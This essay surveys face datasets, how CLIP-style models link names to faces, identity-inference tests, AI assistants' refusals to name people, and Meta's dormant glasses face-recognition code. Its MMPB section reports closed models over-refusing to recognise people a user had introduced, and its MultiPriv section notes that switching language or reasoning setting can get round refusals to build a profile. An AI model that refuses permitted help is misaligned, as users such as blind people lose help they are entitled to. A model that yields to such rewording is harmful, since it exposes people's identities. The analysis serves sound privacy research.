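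Microsoft took the dataset's website down in April 2019, the same month the Financial Times published an article, based on Harvey's findings, about research that Microsoft employees had done with a Chinese military university. News of the removal came out in June, when Roberts (2019) noted in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy* that the collection had "quietly disappeared". Microsoft said it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*.

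Microsoft never gave privacy as its reason for deleting the data. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, infer that it was the reason from the timing and because competition data isn't usually deleted when the competition ends. This seems right, but the official explanation had a practical drawback, since it included no instruction to stop using the pictures.

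### What happened after the withdrawal

Many people kept using copies of MS-Celeb-1M. By June 2019 a complete copy was on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers. That October, a face recognition competition with prizes from Huawei offered a 25-gigabyte download of cropped faces from the dataset. Harvey found that in November, researchers at Microsoft itself published a paper that used the dataset and put a smaller version of it online.

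Peng and colleagues collected 1,404 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it, and read about a fifth of them. In that sample, they counted 54 uses in papers from 2020, the year after the dataset was withdrawn. If the sample is typical, the total for that year would be around 270. This is probably too low, because they couldn't find every derived dataset and didn't count uses outside published research.

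Deleting the original dataset had little effect because much of its content existed elsewhere. Peng and colleagues found five derived datasets that still contained the pictures, as well as 20 GitHub repositories with models trained on them. The original licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing the data on. Three of the 21 model collections they identified kept the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use.

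Many developers seem to think that a licence on data doesn't apply to a model trained on it. One wrote in an online discussion that people assume this because the alternative would be "extremely inconvenient". The withdrawal may have made the problem worse, since Microsoft took down the website that had the licence.

An apology also did little to stop researchers from using DukeMTMC, a dataset of pedestrians filmed by several cameras at Duke University. In June 2019, one of its creators apologised and admitted that the team had broken the rules for research on people. Peng and colleagues still counted 73 uses in their sample of papers from 2020. The apology had not appeared in any official notice about the dataset, so researchers who downloaded a derived version might never have seen it.

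There is some evidence that use later declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues found. But the count of four came from a Google search for the dataset's name, which would miss projects that use a derived dataset with another name or don't disclose their training data.

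Peng and colleagues recommend that creators attach a clear notice to every withdrawn dataset and state whether its licence covers trained models. Conferences could also require authors to confirm that they haven't used withdrawn data. These steps would probably help with researchers who don't know a dataset has been withdrawn. They wouldn't stop a company that doesn't publish its work, and Peng and colleagues say they aren't trying to address malicious users.

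Withdrawing a dataset also stops critics from examining it. For this reason, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of a large collection of captioned web pictures, argues for a stricter licence instead. Harvey could count the journalists in MS-Celeb-1M only because he had the list. But open access to a dataset of faces lets anyone use it, not only critics, so having the creators approve each request seems better than either withdrawal or open access.

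In August 2026, the *VoxCeleb* page at the South Korean university KAIST let anyone download links to the YouTube videos and the times at which each person speaks, but users had to request the sound and video files. Distributing links has the advantage that a video deleted from YouTube also drops out of the dataset for new users. However, the uploader, who can delete the video, may not be the person in it.

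Unofficial copies also weaken these controls. Academic Torrents' *voxceleb* offers the sound files to anyone. Its description says that the creators no longer provide access, but KAIST's request form contradicts this. A user called ProgramComputer says in *Use HuggingFace for large files and remove creds*, a discussion on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, that they uploaded VoxCeleb files without asking the authors, because the licence allowed it.

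VoxCeleb also remains in use through models trained on it. The speech analysis program Praat includes a model trained on VoxCeleb2 that distinguishes voices. Praat's *VoxCeleb CC-BY-4.0 license* page reproduces the dataset's licence on the grounds that a model inherits the licence of its training data, whereas many of the developers in Peng and colleagues' study assumed it does not.

### The public-figure argument

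Guo and colleagues said they used celebrities rather than private people because the public is interested in celebrities, so software that recognises them has many uses, such as image search and captions for news pictures. There is also plenty of published material about celebrities, which makes it possible to build a dataset that other researchers can use. Police forces, by contrast, have many labelled faces but can't share them.

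This rests on a more general argument that public figures have already accepted exposure. Strangers recognise them in the street, their publicists hand out photographs, and their birthdates are on Wikipedia. The argument seems strong for film stars in films, since naming an actor in an iQIYI drama reveals little that isn't in the credits.

The case for using public figures gets weaker as the term "public figure" gets broader. By Guo and colleagues' own count, more than 90% of their million "celebrities" appeared in fewer than 30 web documents. Fewer than 100,000 appeared in 30 or more, so even the group whose pictures Microsoft distributed must have included some people with less coverage than that. The writer Adam Greenfield, who was in the dataset, told the Financial Times, "I am in no sense a public person", in a report republished by BusinessDay. The people the Financial Times contacted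 hadn't known they were included.

Other datasets have similar problems. Harvey's Exposing.ai project describes IARPA Janus Benchmark C as a set of photographs and video stills of 3,531 named people, many of them activists, artists and journalists. Sun and colleagues call everyone in WIKIPerson a celebrity, but its entries cover crime as well as politics and sport. Their ethics statement covers the content of the pictures and the annotators' pay but doesn't mention the people pictured. The youngest person in iQIYI-VID was born in 2012 and was at most six when the dataset came out, too young to have given consent.

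Including journalists in these datasets is especially problematic because many are known by name but not by face, and some of their work depends on not being recognised. Harvey notes that Huawei, which used MS-Celeb-1M in its research, later helped to build a system for Chinese authorities to track foreign journalists. He doesn't show that the system used the dataset, but a reporter would have had good reason to refuse such a use.

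Really famous people have also agreed to less than the argument assumes. An actor's contract with a studio doesn't obviously cover helping a surveillance company to improve its software. (Whether companies may lawfully collect such pictures is a separate question, and the answer depends on where they do it.)

Being in the training data also makes people slightly easier for a model to identify. Dulhanty and Wong (2020) tested a face recognition model trained on MS-Celeb-1M by having it search for people among a million pictures of others. The right person came first in 79.71% of searches for people in the training data and in 75.73% of searches for people who weren't. The extra exposure is small, and a celebrity is easy to find anyway. It seems worse that nobody asked these people's permission, and that by the time they found out, they had no way of getting their pictures back.

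The 75.73% matters more for everyone else. The model was almost as good at finding people it had never seen, because it had mostly learned from celebrities how to tell faces apart in general. A company could combine the same encoder with a gallery of its employees, or of people who had attended a protest. *EACELEB*'s system for collecting data starts from a name, so it could probably also collect clips of a local councillor or a teacher with enough videos online.

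An encoder trained on paid volunteers who had all signed consent forms could also be used to identify strangers, so this objection applies to face recognition in general and gives no special reason to avoid celebrity datasets. It still limits what the public-figure argument can justify, because even if everyone in MS-Celeb-1M had been a film star who was happy to be included, their agreement would not have covered the strangers whom the resulting software can identify.

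## What CLIP learned about names and faces

CLIP could often name the people in Sun and colleagues' test because it had learned names from captions on the web. OpenAI trained it as a general model for matching pictures with text, not to connect faces with identities, which was the purpose of KVQA and MS-Celeb-1M.

### How captions teach names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose embeddings can be compared with each other. For each batch of captioned pictures, training adjusts the parameters so that each picture's embedding moves closer to the embedding of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

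Nobody tells CLIP which words matter for matching captions to pictures. If only one caption in a batch mentions a dog, it helps to recognize dogs. If several captions mention film premieres and only one names Jodie Foster, recognizing her face singles out the right picture when the word "premiere" can't. Names help with matching just as other words do, so the model learns to link them to faces even though nobody asked for face recognition.

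To classify a picture, a user writes several possible captions and CLIP compares the picture with each. It multiplies each cosine similarity by a scale factor *s* and converts the results into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\,s\cos(x,z_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,s\cos(x,z_j)}}$$

Here *x* is the embedding of the picture and *z*<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of caption *i*. Suppose *s* is 100 and the picture shows a woman called Ana Silva.

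| Caption | Cosine similarity | Multiplied by 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of Ana Silva" | 0.27 | 27 | 87.6% |
| "a photo of Beth Moore" | 0.25 | 25 | 11.8% |
| "a photo of Carla Young" | 0.22 | 22 | 0.6% |

The first two similarities differ by only 0.02, but this makes Ana's name *e*² or about 7.4 times as probable as Beth's. The probabilities add up to 1, so one name gets the highest probability even if the model was never trained on images of the person. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to recognize her.

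### The identity inference test

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, designed a test for whether a model's training data included pictures of a particular person together with their name. The tester needs the name, some photos and a way to run the model, but no access to its parameters or training data. The test has five steps:

1. Collect several photos of the person. Hintersdorf and colleagues used up to 30.
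2. List many candidate names, including the real one. They used 1,000, made by combining common American first and last names.
3. Put every name into several wordings. They used 21, such as "a photo of X", "a person named X" and "X at a gala".
4. For each wording, have the model choose the most probable name for each photo, and keep the name it chooses most often.
5. Count the wordings for which that name is the real one. If the count reaches a threshold, conclude that the person was in the training data.

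With *N* wordings, the count in the last step is

$$S=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[z_n^{*}=z_{\text{real}}\right]$$

where *z*\*<sub>n</sub> is the winning name for wording *n*, and the bracket counts as 1 if the two names are the same and 0 otherwise. A small version with five photos of Ana and three wordings might go like this:

| Wording | Names chosen for the five photos | Winner | Adds to *S* |
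|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of X" | Ana, Ana, Beth, Ana, Carla | Ana | 1 |
| "a person named X" | Beth, Ana, Beth, Carla, Beth | Beth | 0 |
| "X at a gala" | Ana, Ana, Carla, Ana, Ana | Ana | 1 |

The count is 2. Hintersdorf and colleagues set the threshold at 1, so a single correct wording would have been enough.

That sounds lenient, but they argue that a lucky result is very unlikely. The chance of guessing the right name is 1/1,000 for one photo, so it would be (1/1,000)ᵏ for *k* photos. This assumes that the guesses are independent, which they aren't, because all the photos show the same face. A model that wrongly connects Ana's face with some name will probably do so in most of her photos. If the winning name for each wording is in effect one random draw from 1,000, 21 wordings give a false alarm about 2% of the time.

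### How often the test was right

To be certain who was in the training data, Hintersdorf and colleagues trained their own models. They started with Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 2.8 million captioned pictures whose makers had replaced names with general words such as "actor". They chose 200 actors, added pictures of 100 of them with captions that gave their names, and left out the other 100. They trained 18 models, using three designs and between one and 75 pictures per person.

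With 75 pictures per person, the test detected more than 95% of the people in the dataset and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of those who weren't, which is about the rate expected by chance. The hit rate is remarkable because 75 pictures make up less than 0.003% of the dataset.

The researchers also tested models that others had trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million captioned web images. The captions mentioned all 507 actors they first looked up, as well as 10 of 18 European celebrities they had picked in the hope that they would be missing. They kept only people with fewer than 300 appearances, which left 144 who were in the dataset and eight who were not.

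| Training data | People included | People absent | Hit rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M, 75 pictures per person | 100 | 100 | above 95% | below 1.8% |
| LAION-400M, under 300 pictures per person | 144 | 8 | above 69% | 0% |

The zero in the last row is based on only eight people. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of people absent from the training data would still flag none of the eight about 6% of the time, so the controlled experiment is a better guide to false alarms. The hit rate for LAION-400M may be too low, because Hintersdorf and colleagues counted appearances by searching captions for names, and a caption can name someone who isn't in the picture.

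The test was more likely to find people who had more pictures in the training data. In the controlled experiment, it found about two in three people with 10 pictures and 24.9% of those with only one. The models went through the dataset 50 times during training, so even a single picture was used repeatedly. Among people with 25 to 50 pictures in LAION-400M, the test found about three in five using the largest model.

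Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that more capable models leak more about their training data, but the evidence is mixed. The largest of the three LAION-400M models had a hit rate 11.75% above that of the smallest, whereas model size made no visible difference in the controlled experiment.

### Using the test as evidence

A positive result shows that a model connects a face with a name more strongly than with the other names on the list. The best explanation is usually that the face and name appeared together in its training data. But if 999 names are typically American and the real one is Japanese, a model might choose the Japanese name for any face it classifies as Japanese, even if that person wasn't in the training data. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest using candidate names from the same culture as the real one, though their own list didn't do this for the Europeans. It is mildly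 reassuring that none of the eight Europeans absent from the training data produced a false positive.

A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the test missed up to about 30% of the people in LAION-400M and can't find someone whose pictures were captioned without their name.

Hintersdorf and colleagues propose that people use the test, even in court, to show that a company trained a model on their pictures without consent. An individual has few other ways to find out, because companies often keep their training data secret and searching hundreds of millions of pictures for one person is slow. A company can lose models trained this way. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete models it had trained on users' photos without their specific consent.

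A positive result is more reliable when a larger share of the people tested were in the training data. Suppose the test flags 70% of the people who were in the data and 1.8% of those who were not. If 1,000 people take it and 100 of them were in the data, it flags 70 people correctly and about 16 wrongly. If only 10 were in the data, it flags seven correctly and about 18 wrongly, so most of the people flagged would be mistaken if they accused the company. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people who were in the data.

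Even a correct result doesn't show which picture the developer used or where it came from. The developer may also have built on an encoder that someone else had trained. The test therefore seems to give a regulator or a court good reason to demand the training records, but it seems weak evidence on its own.

It also requires photos, which someone worried about privacy may not want to upload. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only a name, but it is for image generators, which work in the opposite direction, from a name to a face. The tester asks for four pictures of "Jodie Foster", for example. If all four show the same woman, the generator has probably learned her face, because it tends to invent a different face each time for an unfamiliar name. The test also checks whether the faces resemble those generated for other names, as invented faces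 often do.

Alper and colleagues tried this on 1,269 public figures and on altered versions of their names, such as "Jolie Fuster". With the generator Stable Diffusion XL, the test distinguished real names from altered ones 79% of the time, and 90% of the time for the more famous half. For the least famous tenth, it did about as well as guessing on all four generators. That would be expected if the generators hadn't learned those faces, but it means the test has been shown to work mainly for celebrities. Alper and colleagues advise against treating its result for any one name as conclusive.

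### From a face to stored facts

CLIP is an old model, and it can only compare pictures with captions that someone else has written. Newer vision-language models connect an image encoder, in some cases CLIP's own, to a language model that can answer questions. The language model has usually learned facts about well-known people from text, so it can give a celebrity's birthplace or spouse once it has identified the person in the picture.

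Early models of this kind were bad at combining the two steps. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* tested this with a dataset of mostly celebrities, using only the subjects that each model could name from a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has CLIP's encoder, answered 45.3% of questions correctly when given the subject's name and 27.6% when given the picture. For the newer Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. A common mistake was to answer a question about someone's spouse with the name of the person in the picture.

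The researchers looked for the cause inside LLaVA, which processes its input in a series of layers. They gave the model one picture, such as LeBron James, then partway through replaced its internal representation of that picture with that of another, such as the Spotify logo. When they made the swap at any layer up to the 14th, the model always named the subject of the second picture, so it had apparently not yet used its stored information about the first. If the model finishes identifying a subject only after its middle layers, it has few layers left to retrieve a fact about that subject.

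*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar explanation for subjects of all kinds. Of the 14 models the researchers tested, 11 recalled facts less well from pictures than from text. In the worst ones, the subject became recognisable too late for the early layers that retrieve facts to use it. When they copied the output of those layers from a text-only model into three LLaVA models, they corrected 35% of the failed answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied it to random positions.

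Late recognition is probably only part of the explanation. *Performance Gap* also reports that two of its models could recognise some subjects in the first few layers, and that accuracy dropped slightly more for those subjects. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) suggests that models never fully learn to connect a picture with stored facts, whatever their size or design.

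Reasoning has since removed much of this obstacle. When Venhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, its accuracy rose from 73% to 79% on pictures and from 77% to 79% on text. This makes sense because a model that first writes down a name can then answer as if the user had supplied it.

Most errors now occur in recognising the subject, so Min and colleagues tried to help 2026 reasoning models by inserting text into their reasoning. A general description of the picture raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised it by 13.3 points.

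They then trained two small models to look for such details, excluding everything in the test sets from the training. Before the training, Qwen3.5-9B recognised the subject in all eight attempts for 693 of 2,264 pictures, and afterwards it did so for 794. The model can't have learned about these subjects from this training, so it must already have stored links that it had used unreliably. A model that fails to name someone may therefore still have the link. However, a face may offer fewer details that a model can put into words than a landmark or a painting does.

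A model can also join facts it learned separately. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, researchers taught a small model to name 100 invented people from generated pictures. In separate examples, they taught it a "favourite number" for each name, as a stand-in for private data. The model never saw a picture and a number together, but it gave the right number for 65% of new pictures of these people. When it had learned the names from written descriptions instead, it gave the right number for only 11% of new descriptions.

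So a photo captioned with a name on one website and a page about that person on another can be enough for a model to connect the face with the facts. The 65% may overstate how well this works with faces, because each invented person had a fixed hairstyle and clothes, which the model could also have used. The same study found that the way a developer tries to remove a link matters. A model that had learned names from pictures could still name the pictures almost as well after being retrained on descriptions with the wrong names.

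Private photos raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *DP^2-VL* (2026) considers an attacker who collects someone's photos and trains an existing model further on them. Its dataset is designed to test whether the model then learns who people are and what they are connected with. It covers seven everyday situations, with ten people in each and about 25 pictures per person.

### What an audit found in CommonPool

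Companies rarely say what their training data contains, so the best evidence comes from public datasets. DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023 for training models like CLIP, has 12.8 billion captioned pictures from the web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples.

They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and medical condition. They also found 142 samples that gave a person's full name with their religion, race or sexual orientation, and 139 of these showed a face.

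To count CVs, Hong and colleagues searched the text inside the pictures for words such as "resume" and downloaded 3,634 matches. Of these, 805 were legible documents that didn't look fake. They then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year. This left 168 CVs of real people, which suggests between 136,000 and 200,000 in the whole dataset. The true number is probably higher, since the count missed CVs in most other languages and those of people with no public profile.

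Many of the CVs included a photo and a date of birth, and some gave details about other people, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children. A CV with a photo puts a face, a name and a biography in the same image. Most applicants wrote their CVs for employers, but 20 of the 168 appeared on more than one image-hosting site, and the applicants may not have put them there.

CommonPool's download software blurs faces unless the user turns this off, but it can blur only the faces its detector finds. Hong and colleagues checked 100,000 random pictures with Amazon's face detector. In 1,445 of them, it found a face and CommonPool's detector found none. The researchers looked at these pictures and confirmed human faces in 854. This implies that blurring misses every face in 100 to 119 million pictures.

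Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 pixels in area, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. Of the 854 pictures, 52 are more worrying because they came with a name, in the picture or in the caption. If the sample is typical, the full dataset has nearly 7 million pictures like these, though the name won't always belong to the face.

CommonPool's makers warned in *DataComp* (2023) that face detection could fail, that distinctive clothing could identify some celebrities and athletes, and that captions probably contained names. Like the VoxCeleb page, CommonPool provides links instead of the pictures themselves, but it includes the captions, which remain after a host deletes a picture. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in Hong and colleagues' sample no longer worked, but anyone could still read the captions, including any names.

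The audit shows what a model could learn from CommonPool, but not what any model did learn. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization* gives some idea of the risk from text inside pictures. It printed a number on each training picture and trained a model only to name the person. Statistical traces of the numbers were detectable in the model afterwards, but attempts to extract a number almost always failed. This result is more reassuring for a passport number that appears in one picture than for a name that appears in many.

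### Taking names out of captions

If CLIP learns names from captions, removing the names before training is an obvious remedy, and much easier than making a trained model forget someone. Conceptual Captions 3M replaced actors' names with "actor", and Conceptual 12M and Who's Waldo also removed or masked names in captions. The model can then learn what actors tend to look like, but the caption no longer gives it a name to connect with a particular face.

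There is indirect evidence that masking names works. In the experiment by Hintersdorf and colleagues, the models almost never picked the right name for actors whose named pictures had been left out of the training data. But the researchers chose actors who rarely appeared in the original dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is trained on hundreds of pictures of someone whose name is masked.

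Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that masking names would be enough, because other words in a caption can also identify a person. "The actor who plays Beckett in *Castle*" fits one woman, a job title together with a small town may fit one private person, and usernames identify people too. Removing all such details would also remove much of what makes captions useful for training.

Names also appear inside the pictures, on CVs, name badges and screenshots. In the CommonPool sample, software flagged possible names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million pictures. Many of these were false detections, so the counts are unreliable, but cleaning only the captions would probably miss a large share of the names. Developers who mask names automatically have to rely on similar software, which will delete some harmless words and leave some names in place.

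Even perfect masking would only keep the link between names and faces out of the model, and a user can supply it again from outside. Messina, Vadicamo and colleagues built a system to do this in *Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval*. They wanted to let broadcasters search their archives for a named person in a particular scene, which CLIP does badly for people who weren't in its training data. Their system removes the name from the search text and looks it up in a gallery of faces. A face encoder turns the matching photo into an embedding, and a small network converts this into something CLIP can read in place of the name. CLIP then searches for "[this face] hitting a ball on the court".

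The gallery's owner can delete a name, but the person in the footage doesn't control the gallery, and anyone with someone's photo and name can add an entry.

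## AI assistants and smart glasses that could name people

Messina and colleagues' system can name only the people someone has put in its gallery. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude may have learned many well-known faces and names in training, so whether it names the person in a picture depends largely on what its developer allows. Smart glasses with a built-in camera raise the same question about people in the street, most of whom are strangers to the wearer and don't know that anyone is looking them up.

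### What the developers allow

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, could recognise some public figures, but OpenAI trained it to refuse to identify people before releasing it in 2023. In the system card, a report on the model's risks published that September, OpenAI said the model refused such requests more than 98% of the time in internal tests.

Blind people noticed the restrictions early, because the app Be My Eyes was already testing GPT-4V as a way to describe their surroundings. Some testers received descriptions of people's faces at first, then stopped getting them. OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe people to these users without naming them.

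In the standing instructions for Claude that it published in 2024, Anthropic similarly told the model to behave as if it couldn't recognise any face. If a user supplied a name, Claude could discuss that person but was not to confirm that the picture showed them. This rule stops the model from using links between faces and names in its parameters, but lets the user provide a link in text.

Other rules cover what users do with a service. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned facial recognition databases built without people's consent. Google's policy of December 2024 banned the use of biometrics without legally required consent, and xAI's policy of January 2025 banned violating people's privacy. It isn't obvious how such general bans apply to someone who asks which actor is in a film still. Companies revise these policies often, so the rules may have changed since.

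### Asking for a celebrity's address

Tests can show how a model responds to requests, which a written policy can't. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on many kinds of risk. For one test, they collected videos of 50 celebrities from sport, entertainment, politics and music, and asked the models for each person's phone number, address and email. The prompt gave the celebrity's name, their occupation, both or neither. Without a name, a model would have to recognise the person before it could recall anything about them.

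The test measured the share of requests that each model refused. Claude 4 Sonnet refused all of them. GPT-4o refused all requests in most versions of the test and at least 96% in the rest. When the prompt gave a celebrity's name but not their occupation, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only 78% of requests for an address, probably 39 of the 50 celebrities.

Some open models' refusals depended heavily on the prompt's wording. ShareGPT4Video refused every request for an address when the prompt gave only the person's occupation, but just 2% when it gave neither name nor occupation. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused no requests for an address when the prompt gave neither.

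The test counted refusals without checking whether the other answers were true, so these low scores don't show that the models gave away anyone's address. A model that made up an address would score as badly as one that revealed a real one, and a small model is much more likely to make one up. The test also doesn't measure identification directly, since a model could name the celebrity and still refuse to give the address.

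A rule about faces also wouldn't cover other ways to identify someone, such as reading the name on a parcel. In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues asked questions about phone screens, licence plates and delivery addresses that appeared briefly in 90 YouTube videos. GPT-4o answered 80% of them correctly.

### What GPT-5 could do when it didn't refuse

In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could build a profile of one person from scattered material. They invented 40 people and made ten images and a written description for each. The material included faces, fingerprints, names, addresses and travel details. Because the people were invented, no model could have learned about them in training, so any link had to come from the material supplied.

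The full benchmark has 7,414 questions in nine tasks. In some tasks, a model only has to find or read private information in a picture. In others, it must decide whether two images show the same person, match a picture to a text, or work from a face to a location and then to an identity. The table gives results for these harder tasks. The first column of figures counts refusals as wrong answers, and the second excludes them.

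| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when it answered | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 87% | 88% | 1% |
| Llama 4 | 84% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 has the lowest accuracy in the table across all questions, but when it answered, it was right about as often as the best models. Its 91% accuracy on those answers may slightly overstate its ability, because it could have refused more of the difficult questions than the easy ones. Still, most of the protection evidently came from refusals rather than from an inability to do the task.

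That protection varied with the reasoning setting and the language. GPT-5 refused 30% of the questions at its low reasoning setting and 68% at its high one. At the low setting, it refused more often in English (35%) than in Chinese (24%), but at the medium setting it refused more often in Chinese (56%) than in English (43%). The invented people needed the same protection in both languages. Someone who wanted a profile could try again with another setting or language.

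The models refused an average of 4.0% of questions in the task most like CrossOmni's, matching pictures of a person to text, compared with 7.9% for re-identification and 11.2% for the single-step questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 both got 96.3% right in English, and even GPT-5 got 88.9%. The scores are all multiples of 1/27, so there were probably only 27 English questions, and the differences between good models mean little. But the models were clearly good at this task, and their developers had apparently done less to prevent it than other kinds of inference.

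MultiPriv tests what happens once someone has gathered photos and documents about a person, as a stalker might. It doesn't cover a passer-by with one snapshot. Its ten images per person are also tidier than a real collection would be.

### Refusing to recognise a friend

A model can also refuse too much. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 23 models could learn about particular people, pets and objects from a user. The user introduces someone with two photos or a short description, using a placeholder instead of a name. The model then has to say whether that person is in a new picture, or which of several activities they would enjoy, without ever having to work out who a stranger is.

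The table compares the average accuracy of open models with that of five closed ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Subject of the questions | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Recognising animals | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| Recognising characters | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Recognising people | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| People's preferences | 52.8% | 37.0% |

On average, the closed models did better with pets and objects but worse with people. Individual models varied widely, so the averages alone are weak evidence that refusals caused the lower scores on people. Kim and colleagues therefore searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "Unknown". All the closed models except Gemini avoided some questions about people. The highest count for any model was 2,237 of 7,501 questions, or 30%.

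The refusal count is probably too low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer Claude model in the test. It often described the picture without answering the question, and the search for refusal phrases didn't count those answers.

One open model, InternVL2.5-78B, also refused to recognise people, although it had ranked first of the 23 models on general tests. It was the only model in its family that the public could use through a web chatbot, so Kim and colleagues suspect it had extra safety filters.

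Kim and colleagues conclude that the closed models treat questions about identity as a privacy matter. They quote GPT-4o's explanation of its own refusal, but this is poor evidence of OpenAI's policy, because a model asked to explain itself will write something plausible even though it may have no information about why its developer trained it that way. The pattern of refusals is better evidence, and it suggests that training against naming strangers also stopped these models from recognising people the user had introduced.

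### What a refusal protects

Developers can train a model to refuse to name people, which is useful because the link between a person and their name is hard to delete from the model's parameters. When a company does this for a popular assistant, it makes identification harder for a very large number of curious or malicious users.

One assistant's refusal to name people doesn't protect anyone from the users of other services. Qwen3-VL, which refused 1% of MultiPriv's questions, is an open model that people can run on their own computers. Someone who wants to identify a stranger would probably do better with a face search engine, since an assistant's parameters mostly link names to faces for people who appear often on the web. Refusals therefore protect celebrities most, and they are already the easiest people to identify.

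The link also stays in the model, as it did in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The gap between GPT-5's two MultiPriv scores shows how much ability a refusal can hide. That ability is available again if a developer relaxes the rule or a user finds a wording that the training didn't cover.

An assistant's refusal to name people disadvantages blind users more than sighted ones. A sighted person can see that a friend has arrived at a café or recognise a politician in a photo, but a blind person who asks an assistant who is there may be told only that there is a woman with short hair. Even in *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, a release announcing a letter that criticises Meta's plans, Senator Merkley's office accepts that face recognition "may offer real benefits" for blind users.

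Much of this benefit doesn't require a system that can name strangers. A blind person mostly needs to recognise family, friends and colleagues, who could agree to be in a small gallery. Letting assistants recognise only people who have agreed seems better than banning them from recognising anyone, and MMPB suggests that some assistants have been closer to the ban.

A good objection is that an assistant can't tell whether a photo was taken by a friend or a stalker. Asking the person in the photo to confirm on their own phone would help, but it would make the tool less convenient and wouldn't cover the other people whose faces the camera has to check before it finds that person.

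### Glasses that look people up

In 2024, two Harvard students showed that smart glasses can be used to identify strangers without a company offering this as a product. Their demonstration, I-XRAY, combined Meta's camera glasses with existing online services to find strangers' names and personal details within minutes. The students said they wanted to raise awareness, did not release their code, and published advice on how to opt out of some of the services. A face search engine already linked faces to names, so neither the glasses nor an assistant's parameters had to contain that link, and an assistant that refused to name faces would have made little difference.

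In February 2026, The New York Times reported on an internal Meta memo about a feature the company was considering, called Name Tag. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026), Name Tag would let wearers of Meta's glasses identify someone in view and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Engineers had reportedly considered one version limited to people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and another that covered a wider set of people.

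The memo also discussed releasing the feature during a "dynamic political environment", when critics would be busy with other things. In March, three senators warned Meta in a letter that the glasses could link thousands of people's faces to "names, workplaces, or personal profiles" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In April, Meta said it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before any release.

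### What the code did

On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that Meta had been adding parts of a face-recognition feature, called NameTag in the code, to its Meta AI phone app since January. The app had more than 50 million downloads, and people need it to use key features of the glasses. Two outside researchers reproduced the main findings: Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and a security researcher who uses the name Buchodi.

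Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, published the technical details. The code handled a picture in five steps:

1. A small model found the faces in the picture.
2. Another model cropped each face and lined it up.
3. A larger model turned the face into an embedding of 2,048 numbers.
4. The app compared this embedding with those in a database on the phone, using cosine similarity.
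5. If it found a match, the app showed a notification with the person's name. Otherwise, it saved the cropped face and its embedding in a folder called "NameTagsPending".

Buchodi ran this code on a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. When the database was empty, the app saved his face and embedding in the folder. When Buchodi put one embedding in the database first, the phone displayed "Person recognized" and "Recognized Michel Foucault", and the app added nothing to the folder.

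The test shows that the parts worked together. It did not measure their accuracy, because the database held only one face and the app had nobody else to confuse him with.

There was no evidence that Meta was identifying people through the glasses, only that it had distributed most of what it would need to do so. Buchodi had to start the code directly because ordinary users had no button for it, and the screen that the notification was supposed to open was missing. Meta could remotely update the part of the app that contained the database, but Buchodi did not see it send any names or faces there. Nobody outside Meta knew whose faces the database would contain.

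The folder is the most troubling part of the design. It kept only the faces that the app couldn't match, and they stayed on the phone even after a restart. These people would have had the least reason to expect the app to keep their faces. The folder's name suggests that the faces were kept so they could be named later. If the app later received a name, it could also apply it to earlier encounters, much as Gui and colleagues' system names a film character it has already seen.

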